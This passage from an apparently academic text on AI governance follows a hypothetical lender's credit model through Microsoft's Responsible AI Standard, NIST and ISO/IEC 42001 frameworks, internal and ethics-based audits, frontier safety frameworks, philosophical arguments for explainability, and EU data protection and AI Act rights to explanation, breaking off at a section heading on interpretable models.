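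The team may set the limit as an absolute or a relative difference, and the choice can determine whether the model passes. If the model approves 62% of men and 54% of women, the gap is 8 percentage points, which exceeds a 5-point limit, but the women's rate is 13% lower than the men's, which is within a 20% limit. For a loan with stricter terms, where the model approves 10% of men and 6% of women, the gap of 4 points is within the first limit, but the women's rate is 40% lower, which exceeds the second. Microsoft prescribes no figure for either kind of limit, so the team that writes the criterion decides how demanding the company's promise of fairness will be.

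The people disadvantaged by that choice may have no say in it. In the Standard, Microsoft recommends but does not require that teams work with members of the affected groups to understand the risks.

### The impact assessment

The team records its chosen groups in an impact assessment, which it has to start while still defining the product. The *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template*, also from Microsoft (2022), has spaces for the people who will use the system to make decisions, the people those decisions will be about, and the benefits and harms each group may experience. The team also has to describe predictable failures. For the lender, these would include refusing someone who would have repaid and approving someone who will default.

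The team must state on the form whether the system could affect a person's access to credit or the terms of that credit, and the answer determines how much scrutiny the model gets. If it could, the model may be a Sensitive Use, and the team has to report it to Microsoft's central Office of Responsible AI. The wording covers credit limits as well as refusals, so it would have applied to the Apple Card. But the team fills in the form itself and has a reason to answer "no" if it is in a hurry.

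For every model, the team must also document how well each input and output represents the concept it is supposed to represent. This requirement might have helped with the health algorithm that used the cost of care as a measure of need. A reviewer who read "we use past spending to represent medical need" would at least have seen the questionable assumption. The lender's team would likewise have to document whether missing a payment within two years, for example, is a good measure of being a bad borrower.

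Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. Each part of the company identifies its own reviewers, and the form records their names and roles, the date and any comments. The reviewers confirm that the document "benefitted from collaborative work and different expertise within the team". Because this concerns how the team wrote the document, a reviewer could truthfully sign it for a model that later turns out to treat women badly.

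### Testing and release

When the model is ready, the team tests it against the release criteria and records the results. If the gap between women and men is too large, the team has to reconsider the training data, the variables, the algorithm and the model's objective. Microsoft concedes that this may appear to affect performance and that "it is seldom clear how to make such trade-offs". It tells teams to consult a lawyer about their approach, including how to document the trade-offs. Legal advice is sensible for a company that could face a discrimination claim, but a lawyer trying to limit liability may want a less detailed record than a regulator or a refused applicant would.

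If a gap still remains, the team must document "any justifiable factors" that account for it. Microsoft gives examples of such factors in its goal on quality of service, including background noise for speech recognition, but gives none in its goal on allocation. The lender's team could write that women in its market have shorter credit histories and release the model with the gap in place. It would then have replaced the standard of equal approval rates with that of equal treatment for applicants with equal credit histories. The team has to record this change, which is better than letting it happen unnoticed, but nobody has to justify it to the women affected.

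Microsoft requires teams to publish for customers the remaining differences and the factors said to justify them. For a credit model, the customer would usually be the bank that buys it. An applicant refused credit is not Microsoft's customer and may not be the bank's either.

The Standard is vaguer about who can approve a product that fails its criteria. If a system misses its criteria for human oversight, for example, the team consults the reviewers about a plan to manage the gap until it can be closed. For a Sensitive Use, the team also consults the Office of Responsible AI. That requirement does not oblige the team to delay the release. For Sensitive Uses that need stricter testing than usual, the Office reviews any failure and decides how to proceed, and the team documents "any changes" to the release criteria. This implies that the Office can relax the criteria after seeing the test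 results.

### Monitoring and appeal

After release, the team repeats the fairness tests at intervals it chooses. It keeps a written procedure that states which events it monitors, how often it reviews them and when it escalates a problem. It also needs a plan for withdrawing the model, with an estimate of how long that would take. If the gap in approval rates grows beyond the limit, the team returns to the reviewers and the Office with a plan to close it. This way, the lender could repair its model for applicants who never complained.

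The Standard offers less to an applicant who does complain. Customers must have a way to report failures, and the public must have a way to send feedback. The people who oversee the system must understand how to override it, and the team must test whether they can in realistic conditions, which is a useful precaution against rubber-stamping. But the Standard does not entitle a refused applicant to have someone reconsider the case. This may be partly because Microsoft mostly supplies software to organisations that make the decisions themselves.

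The lender would have to write this step itself. The step would need a deadline, a record of the reasons for each result, and a credit officer who took no part in the original decision and has the authority to reverse a refusal. The lender would also have to pass those records to the team that monitors the model, since a run of successful appeals by women would be an early sign of a fault.

### The 2026 edition and its records

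Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the rewritten Standard. A Developer Chapter covers the AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for clients, and a Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft uses. Some requirements apply to every model, platform or application. Others apply only in particular scenarios, such as when a system takes actions on a user's behalf. Microsoft keeps these separate so that it can update them without rewriting the rest.

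The Deployer Chapter would suit a lender that buys its credit model from someone else. Staff would study the developer's documentation, evaluate the risks of using the model for their own purpose, and record the remaining risk and their reason for going ahead. They would then monitor the model and report problems to the developer.

Responsibility for the Standard runs from "champions" in the product groups, through division leaders, to a council of corporate vice presidents. Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer lead the council, which holds quarterly oversight meetings, and a committee of the board also follows the programme. For generative AI products, employees answer a few factual questions and software directs them to the requirements that apply. As with the older form, the result depends heavily on the employees' answers, and Microsoft has added quality checks on them.

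Documents like these can show what a company promised and whom it made responsible. An employee can cite them in an argument with a manager, and an outsider can use them to hold the company to its promises. They do not prove that anyone carried out the steps, or did so carefully.

Microsoft goes some way beyond promises by publishing counts of its reviews. From July 2025 to June 2026, it handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. Nearly 30% of the Sensitive Use cases were custom systems for clients, and 10% of those, about 13 systems, were for financial services. The totals are good evidence that the process exists and that many teams go through it, but they don't show how many launches, if any, the reviewers stopped.

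The report's case studies add detail but are hard to judge. Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and arrange meetings for its user, went through a Sensitive Use review. Microsoft lists the risks the reviewers identified and the safeguards the team built, such as asking for the user's approval before sending a message unless the user has already given it. It says tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to several kinds of failure. The case study gives no scores or pass mark, so a reader cannot tell what result would have delayed the launch.

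### The NIST framework

Microsoft organises this work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. They come from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. Governing means setting policies and assigning responsibility across the organisation. For each system, staff then map its context and the people it may harm, measure the risks, and manage them by deciding what to fix, what to watch and what to abandon.

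Under the framework, organisations should have a process for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal against outcomes. Microsoft's 2022 Standard has no such appeal. Organisations should also decide explicitly whether development or deployment should go ahead.

NIST's framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, on the grounds that this depends on the setting and on laws and norms that change. Two lenders could both follow the framework even if one accepted an 8-point gap in approval rates and the other refused to release a model with a gap above 2 points.

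The government can also change which harms the framework names. Version 1.0 lists fairness, "with harmful biases managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0, which keeps the four headings. If a lender's code of conduct simply promises to follow NIST's framework, NIST can change what the lender has promised by revising the framework.

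The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI in credit decisions and other ordinary business. The framework covers testing, documentation, human control over the system, and internal audit with independent challenge. Examiners can ask to see a bank's records, which gives its staff a practical reason to keep them.

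### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

A company can apply for outside certification of its procedures under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international standards bodies published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation directs its work on AI. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess the risks of its systems and their effects on individuals and society, keep records, audit itself at planned intervals and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, information for users and ways for staff to report concerns.

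Separate certification bodies, not the standards bodies, issue certificates. A certification body examines the organisation's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the documented system. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year.

A certificate means that auditors found the management system, within a stated scope, met the standard at the time of the audit. At the lender, auditors would confirm that it has a procedure for impact assessments and that staff followed it in the files they sampled. This is evidence of conduct, which a published policy cannot provide.

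The certificate does not certify that the lender's model is fair, accurate or legal. The standard sets no maximum gap in approval rates, and the auditors do not have to test the model. A lender could measure an 8-point gap, have the appropriate manager accept it and keep its certificate.

The company also makes several of the choices that determine how much assurance the certificate gives. It defines the scope, so a bank could have its customer service chatbot certified and leave out lending. It may exclude controls in the annex if it justifies each exclusion in a document called a statement of applicability. Its own management approves the risks that remain once the controls are in place.

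Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications, among the products its certification covers. The certification gives a bank that builds a credit model on Foundry some assurance about how Microsoft manages the platform, but it does not cover the model itself, so the bank cannot use it to reassure applicants about the model.

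### Internal audit

Certification auditors see only a sample of a company's records, and they are checking the management system. Auditors inside the company can examine a particular model in depth before anyone uses it. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, designed a procedure for this in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. They called it SMACTR, after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The auditors are employees, but they do not belong to the team that built the system. An audit of the lender's model might run as follows:

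- **Scoping:** The auditors compare the planned use of the model with the lender's principles and consider whom it could harm. They produce an ethical review of the use and a social impact assessment. At this point they can still advise the lender not to build the model.
- **Mapping:** They work out who is responsible for each part of the model and who has a stake in it, partly by interviewing staff about how they made decisions. This produces a map of stakeholders and a written field study. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a system could fail, with their causes and consequences.
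- **Artifact collection:** They use a checklist to gather the documents that the product team should have kept. These include a datasheet on the origin and contents of the training data, and a model card, which gives the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups.
- **Testing:** They try to make the model fail, for instance by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in a detail associated with the applicant's sex. They record the results and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
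- **Reflection:** They compare the results with the principles they started from and work with the product team on a plan to fix the faults. They finish with a summary report and a design history file, an idea from the regulation of medical devices, which brings together the records of how the team developed the system.

Because the auditors ask for evidence at each stage, a missing document is itself a finding. If nobody at the lender can produce a datasheet, the auditors have learned that nobody checked whether the training data contained the prejudices of earlier loan officers. The outputs also let someone reconstruct later who knew what, and when. But the auditors can only recommend changes. The lender's managers decide whether to carry out the plan, and they can release the model before anyone has finished the repairs.

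Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics as a Service*, see promise in internal audit because external auditors often lack the access, knowledge and computing power to examine a system properly. External auditors tend to look at only parts of a system, usually after it has gone into use, when it may already have done harm. Legal protections for trade secrets and customer data can keep them out altogether. Internal auditors avoid most of these problems, but they have a conflict of interest, which is most serious when the system is profitable.

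### Dividing the work with outsiders

Ethics-based auditing is one way to add independence. Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, describe it as a structured check of whether an organisation or system behaves in line with relevant principles. An auditor may review the code, examine the reasons behind decisions, or measure the effects on people. The auditor can come from inside or outside the company but must be independent of the people who run the system.

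The company remains responsible for the system and the values it has chosen. The auditor makes those values visible and checks whether the system's behaviour matches them, but does not settle what ethics requires. If the lender's model approves fewer women because their credit histories are shorter, it would fail an audit against a promise of equal approval rates but pass an audit against a promise to treat applicants with equal credit histories equally. A company can therefore improve its audit results by promising less, unless a law or a regulator sets the standard.

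Morley and colleagues try to close that gap by having the code written outside the company. They take the name "ethics as a service" from cloud computing, where a customer can rent finished software, basic infrastructure, or a platform on which to build its own programs. Their model is the platform, as a compromise between leaving all the ethical work to outsiders and leaving it all to the company. If outsiders did everything, as with finished software, the company would have little room to fit the rules to a particular product. A company that did everything itself would have the freedom of a customer who rents only infrastructure, and could use it to arrange things for appearances.

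Under this arrangement, an independent, multidisciplinary board develops the code of conduct in negotiation with the people the company's products affect. The board sets a process for applying the code, offers a choice of tools shown to work, and audits the whole company's conduct. Employees decide what each principle means for their own product, choose from the tools, and publish who made each decision, when and why. They repeat the process at three points to check whether they are building the right system, whether they are building it properly, and whether it still works as intended once in use.

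The lender's board might include a debt adviser and someone the lender once refused a loan. The lender's engineers would still propose the maximum gap in approval rates, but they would have to justify it in public under a code that the lender did not write alone. This is closer to accountability for reasonableness than anything in Microsoft's 2022 Standard, which requires records but lets the company keep most of them internal.

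The board's power to make the lender act is less clear. Morley and colleagues want the process to include a way to shut down a system that breaches the code, but they don't say who is responsible for stopping development of a harmful one. They also leave open how to select the board, whether to pay its members, and whether it should audit a process it designed. Digital Catapult, a British organisation that supports technology start-ups, was trying out parts of the idea at the time, but Morley and colleagues had no results to report and said nobody yet knew whether it would work in practice.

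### Frontier safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have also written frontier safety frameworks, which cover dangers such as a model helping someone make weapons. A framework sets out the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the tests for those capabilities, the safeguards the developer must have in place if a model has them, and who decides whether the developer can go ahead with the model.

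OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) ties the safeguards a model needs to its capabilities. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The "Critical" threshold is for capabilities that would open unprecedented routes to severe harm. Staff run automated tests and, where necessary, slower investigations with experts. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

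Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also applies its requirements only to highly capable models and leaves less capable ones to the company's general programme. Under the first edition, from February 2025, executive officers or their delegates made the final decision on release. Staff had to make the case to them that the safeguards had reduced the risk to low or medium and that the model's benefits outweighed the remaining risk. Microsoft updated the framework in early 2026 to clarify how it tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control, and says the changes do not alter operational policy.

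Like the lender's maximum gap in approval rates, these thresholds are fixed before the tests, which makes it harder for managers to persuade themselves afterwards that a bad result is acceptable. They are harder to apply than the lender's limit because approval rates can be calculated, whereas deciding what counts as "meaningful help" to a novice takes judgement. A test may also fail to reveal what a model can do. Someone must also judge when safeguards are sufficient, usually with a launch date approaching.

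The developer can also change the rules. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These are sensible conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Microsoft expects to revise its own framework "significantly over time" as the technology and testing methods improve.

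A frontier safety framework governs the people who develop and release a model, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the model should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI (2026) reorganised the Spec in October around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The Spec addresses how the model should answer a user who asks for help with a weapon. If testers find that they can still talk the model into helping, the framework determines which executive must decide whether to delay the launch.

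## Ethical and legal arguments: why procedures are said to need explanations

If nobody knows what a credit model was responding to, a company's reviewers cannot judge the model's risks and its complaints staff cannot correct the model's mistakes. Many of the most accurate systems are opaque. Their developers can inspect every calculation, but there are too many to follow, and no single one means anything a person would recognise. Philosophers disagree about whether organisations may use such systems for serious decisions about people. EU law already gives those people a right to an explanation, with several limits.

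### What an explanation is for

An explanation has four uses in the imagined lender's procedure. A reviewer can use it to find errors before release, such as prejudices the model has learned from earlier loan officers. A credit officer can use it to judge whether to rely on a particular score. The applicant can use it to decide whether to appeal and what to say. If something goes wrong, an auditor can use it to work out whether the fault lay with the data, the developer or the officer, and so who has to put it right.

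These people need different information. The reviewer wants patterns across thousands of applications and can read a technical report. The applicant wants to understand one decision in ordinary language. If she was refused over an unpaid phone bill, it doesn't help her to know that the model generally gives weight to income. The auditor also needs to know who chose each variable and who approved it, which no analysis of the model can reveal.

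The warning from Alpsancar and colleagues that explainability is not valuable in itself raises the question of whom an explanation is for. *Unpacking the Purposes of Explainable AI* (Alpsancar, Matzner and Philippi, 2024) sorts the usual answers into three groups. Functional purposes include debugging a system, and social or economic purposes include satisfying users. Normative purposes serve an ethical principle or a law, and the paper's example is a lender that gives its reasons for rejecting a loan so that the applicant can contest the decision.

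They also argue that explainability is a property of a whole system of people and technology, in which somebody explains something to somebody else. If a lender buys explanation software but doesn't give its complaints staff access to it, the lender's decisions are still not explainable. Goldman Sachs was in roughly this position with the Apple Card.

The purposes can also conflict. Companies often hope that explanations will make customers trust their systems. But a reassuring explanation may persuade an applicant to drop an appeal she would have won, which serves the economic purpose at the expense of the normative one.

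If explanations are only a means to an end, something else might achieve the end better. Critics of explainability say that accuracy does.

### The case for relying on opaque systems

Buijsman sets out three versions of this view. In 2019, Alex John London pointed out that doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing why they worked. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests. London concluded that where people do not understand the underlying causes, hospitals should not put explainability ahead of accuracy.

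In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma supported this view with a theory of knowledge. They argue that a doctor is justified in believing a system's output, such as a recommended chemotherapy dose, if a reliable process produced it. For them, reliability requires both a high test score and expert reason to think that the system's inputs are a sound basis for its conclusions. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail the second requirement even if it tested well, because facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

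Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that explanations are not needed to prevent discrimination either. A lender can find bias by comparing the model's results for different groups, and can reduce it with methods that work on opaque models. The Apple Card investigation gives this some support, because the regulator's statisticians tested for discrimination by comparing outcomes.

Buijsman notes that all three arguments fit Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. An opaque system would be justified in the same way as a criminal court, by reaching the right result often enough.

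The argument is strongest when someone can check the results. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, distinguishes outputs that people can verify from those they cannot. If a system classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can order a biopsy, and the patient gains little from knowing which feature of the mole led to the classification. But a company using a system to find the "best" candidate for a job cannot verify the result, because someone it rejected might have done better. Even with moles, biopsies check only the positive results, since a patient whose cancer the system classified as harmless may never have one.

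Lending has the same problem, because the lender learns whether the people it approved repay their loans but not whether the people it refused would have. Its reliability figures are therefore least informative about the applicants with the most reason to complain. Comparing groups does not help an individual much either, since the model could approve women and men at the same rate and still have refused one woman because of somebody else's debt.

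London's warning also assumes that the explainable system would be less accurate, but Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy. Where a simple model predicts repayment as well as a complex one, London's argument gives the lender no reason to prefer the complex model.

### What people are owed

Other philosophers object that even high accuracy leaves out something owed to the person. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to represent their own interests. An applicant who knows why she was refused a loan can plan, perhaps by paying off a credit card before reapplying, and can hold the lender to account for a mistake. Bram Vaassen makes a related argument from autonomy, that people cannot shape their lives around their own goals if they do not know how the institutions they depend on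 will respond to them. Berman Chan argues that respecting patients' dignity requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis or recommended treatment.

An organisation that decides who gets credit has power over applicants, and AI can increase that power. Seth Lazar argues that in a democracy, those who hold such power must exercise it through legitimate procedures, and that this requires explanations. For Lazar, a system that always produced the best outcome would still not meet this standard on that basis alone, just as Nyrup's dictator lacks legitimate authority even though he feeds the hungry.

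These arguments give people a claim to information, but not necessarily to an explanation of the model's output. Buijsman considers publishing instead the system's goals, how its designers turned them into technical targets, how accurate and biased it is, and how well its human oversight works. A loan applicant could use this information to argue that the lender should not be using the system, but not to show that the lender was wrong about her. A system that is acceptable overall will still make mistakes in individual cases. Buijsman concludes that explanations of individual decisions remain necessary.

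Another reply is that people are opaque too. A loan officer may refuse someone out of irritation and write down "insufficient income". London asks why AI should meet a higher standard than people. One answer is that an applicant can test the officer's stated reason, even if it is insincere, but can't test a bare score. She can prove her income, or point out that the same officer approved someone who earned less, and the bank has to respond.

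### Buijsman's argument from outcomes

Buijsman finds these procedural arguments persuasive, but his main argument does not depend on them. He assumes for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, and tries to show that this view also supports explainability.

Buijsman starts from the fact that AI systems seldom make serious decisions alone. Lawmakers and organisations require human oversight, so a person usually makes the final decision. An accurate model will not improve the decision the applicant receives if the credit officer overrules its correct outputs and accepts its wrong ones. Buijsman cites experiments in which people made both mistakes, sometimes to the point where a better system produced no better decisions. This is the best-supported part of his argument, and it shows that a system's accuracy is not enough to justify using it. However, the lender could respond by removing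 the officer rather than by adding an explanation.

Buijsman next claims that explanations would help the officer tell good outputs from bad ones, though he admits that the evidence is thin. In most studies, people who saw the results of standard explanation methods made decisions that were little better than those of people who did not. He replies that these people were also no better at predicting what the system would do with new inputs, so the methods had not given them any understanding and the studies could not show what understanding would achieve. That interpretation is reasonable, but it also lets him discount most of the evidence against his claim. He adds that people have probably kept up the laborious habit of giving reasons because it improves their decisions. But the habit may also have lasted because reasons help people persuade others, even when the decision is bad.

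His argument about correcting mistakes is stronger. An applicant might object that the lender used false data, lacked relevant information, or reasoned badly from correct data. A list of the data the model used would be enough for the first objection and might be enough for the second, but it would not help with the third. Suppose every entry in her file is correct, and the model lowered her score because she had moved house three times in two years. She could explain that her employer had transferred her each time, but only if she knew the moves had counted against her.

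Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer have proposed a way round this, in which the applicant suggests a different rule for deciding cases like hers and the organisation tests it against the system's existing rule. Buijsman objects that nobody knows exactly what an opaque system's existing rule is. The applicant could point to another system that would have approved her, but she could not show why it was better.

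Explanations might also help developers repair a system, although Buijsman is less confident about this. He gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. The cause was easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour. Subtler errors are harder to diagnose, and even a developer who finds the cause can often only retrain the system on different data. Buijsman concedes that the hope of precise repairs may be "wishful thinking". He sees some promise in research that identifies the parts of a neural network behind a particular behaviour, though changing those parts can have unintended effects.

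He also acknowledges that if an opaque system still leads to better final decisions despite these difficulties, its outcomes give no reason to reject it. Checking this requires measuring the final decisions. The lender's usual test does not do so, because it compares the model's predictions with past repayments.

### Explaining the decision rather than the system

Buijsman thinks nobody can yet properly explain the most complex systems. A strict requirement to explain them would rule them out of all high-stakes work, including work where they do a lot of good. He proposes requiring an explanation of the final decision instead, and giving the AI a role in which people can explain that decision without referring to the AI.

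One of his examples is a system for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests possibilities to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, but leaves the diagnosis to doctors, who can then explain it by the test results. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, and the patient had further tests if either flagged the scan. At a health insurer, the AI pays claims that score highly and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without its help and can therefore explain any rejection.

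The insurer's arrangement would suit the lender quite well. The model would approve the clearest applications, and a credit officer who had not seen the score would decide the rest and write down the reasons. The woman who had moved house three times could discuss her case with the officer who refused her.

This arrangement has some weaknesses, though. The officer would know that the model had not approved the application and might treat that as a bad sign. If the model approved men more readily, women would face a slower and stricter process even with perfectly fair officers, so the lender would still have to compare results by group. Buijsman says approved insurance claims need no explanation because nobody will contest them. This is less true of credit, where approved applicants may still object to a high interest rate or, like the Apple Card complainants, to a low card limit. The lender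 would also have to pay people to examine every likely refusal, which would reduce the savings that made the model attractive.

Robbins is more sceptical about software that tries to explain an opaque system from the outside. The most popular methods score each input by its importance to an output. If such a method showed that race had contributed to a loan refusal, a loan officer could reject the result. But a lender would normally leave race out of the data, and the model could instead use combinations of other details that no one would recognise as substitutes for it. Robbins compares the method to a second committee that guesses at a hiring committee's reasoning without speaking to it. He concludes that these explanations have no ethical value, and that organisations should avoid opaque models wherever they need to understand the result.

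That conclusion goes too far. Robbins allows that an imperfect explanation can help medical researchers by suggesting something to test. It can help an auditor in the same way. If a method suggested that an applicant's college had lowered her score, the lender's auditors could change the college and run the application again to see whether the score changed. They could not use the method to certify that the model was free of bias, and Robbins is right to warn against that.

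### The right to an explanation in data protection law

EU law gives some people enforceable rights over automated decisions, though it does not settle the philosophical dispute. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15 they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

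Credit scoring exposed a gap in these rights. Banks often buy their scores from a credit agency. When an applicant asked for an explanation, the bank could say that it had only received a number, and the agency could say that it had not decided anything. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The applicant can therefore demand an explanation from the agency. As the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court did not decide how much the agency has to tell her.

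The Court answered that question in February 2025, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (CJEU, 2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had not given CK meaningful information, but the city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged this decision, and the Vienna administrative court referred the case to the CJEU in February 2022.

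The Court held that the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision" (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula, which most people could not understand, nor a detailed account of every step meets this duty. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result (a counterfactual explanation).

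Companies can no longer withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret. They must take the claim to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs their interests against the applicant's, as MLex reported in *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings* (2025). The applicant may still not see everything. Antunes (2025), in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, argues that laws and practices that automatically protect trade secrets from disclosure now need revision.

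This is close to what Vredenburgh wants, and the words "actually applied" count against explanations that are merely plausible. But few people will spend years in court over a phone contract. The right also depends on how large a part the automated system played. If the lender adopted Buijsman's arrangement, in which officers decide the difficult cases without seeing a score, the refusal would probably not count as solely automated. The applicant would be more likely to get a useful explanation but would have no right to one under Article 22.

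### Article 86 and the delayed AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers some decisions in which a human takes part. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, choosing job candidates and helping judges interpret the facts and the law. Article 86 excludes systems used for safety in critical infrastructure, such as water supply and road traffic.

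The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, so a refused applicant would ask the bank, not the software company, for an explanation. This right is closer to Buijsman's position than the GDPR is, because it concerns the decision as well as the system. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Article 86 has no rule on trade secrets, but it allows exceptions under other EU or national law, so a company could still try to rely on such an exception.

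The Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The reason lawmakers gave was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

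The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. People formally have this right already, but other provisions may leave them little chance to use it. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk were postponed, so a lender could argue that its credit model will not legally be high-risk until December 2027. The Act also exempts systems that are already on the market or in use when the high-risk duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Only the Act's list of banned practices still applies to them. A lender that starts using a model in November 2027 might therefore owe no explanations under Article 86 for years. It is unclear whether retraining the model on new data would count as a significant change.

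The delay also affects the quality of explanations. Article 13 requires developers to give their customers enough information to interpret a system's output, but that duty also does not apply until December 2027. Until then, a bank that wants to explain a decision has to obtain the information by contract. The Omnibus also weakened an earlier duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A credit officer who has to explain a refusal may therefore not understand the system well enough to do so.

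### Contesting AI in court

The use of AI in courts shows why a right to "an explanation" is not specific enough. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, examine systems that assist judges, such as one used in Sweden to predict whether prisoners will reoffend and one that a Rotterdam court has tested for drafting criminal verdicts. They argue that people cannot effectively contest an output without knowing how the system reached it. The GDPR right will rarely help, because a human judge still makes the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act does cover such systems, although those already in public use may have until August 2030 to comply.

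EU lawmakers and the CJEU have said that explanations should help people exercise their rights, but they have not said why it matters that a litigant can contest a decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar show that the answer affects what a court would have to explain.

Under one theory, associated with the American judge Richard Posner, legal procedure should minimise the combined cost of wrong verdicts and running the courts. On this view, a court should explain its AI only when that prevents errors that would cost more than the explanation. A small traffic fine might not justify one, although a faulty system would repeat the same error in thousands of cases. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held instead that people have a right to the verdict the law entitles them to, even if society as a whole is worse off. On his view, a litigant would need a faithful explanation, because a false one would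 not reveal the real error. But Dworkin's followers could not accept a less accurate system just because it was easier to explain.

In other theories, taking part is valuable for its own sake. If contesting a decision matters because it respects the litigant as a reasoning person, a plausible explanation might be enough, even if it is not faithful to how the decision was made. Judges' private motives are hidden too, and litigants argue with the reasons given in the judgment. Another theory emphasises whether the court treats people as equals and listens to them. It requires explanations that an ordinary litigant can understand, but these need not be faithful either.

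Metikoš and van Domselaar warn that a court could give someone a polite, clear but false explanation, so that the person felt respected while the error remained. They prefer the theory based on equal treatment, but add that litigants must have a real chance of correcting mistakes. Explanations should therefore be faithful and specific to the case. If that requires a simpler model, courts should use one, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

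Metikoš and van Domselaar hope that litigants who understand the system will catch its errors and so recover some of the lost accuracy. They offer no measurements, and their own account gives reasons to doubt this. Most litigants and their lawyers cannot examine an AI system, and courts may use AI most in cases such as welfare disputes, where people have little money for expert help. Metikoš and van Domselaar respond that courts have a duty to help litigants contest the system, which would add to the cost.

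Their standard is realistic for a short risk score, where a prisoner could check every item. It is much harder to meet with a large language model that drafts a verdict, and they acknowledge that requiring interpretable models might exclude such systems from legal proceedings. Buijsman's standard would let a judge use such a system for preparatory work, provided the judge reached the verdict independently and could defend it without mentioning the AI. A litigant who suspected that the judge had simply signed the draft would struggle to prove it unless the court had kept a record of what the system wrote.

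## Mathematical and technical results: what explanation methods deliver

A court can order a lender to explain why it refused a loan, but the lender can only offer an explanation that some method can produce. Researchers have developed three main types of method. Inherently interpretable models are simple enough for people to follow directly. Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. Counterfactual explanations state what change in the input would have changed the output. Developers mostly use attribution and counterfactuals on finished models that nobody can follow.

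Each family can give true information about the same refusal and still leave the applicant with a different idea of what to do next.

### Models that people can read

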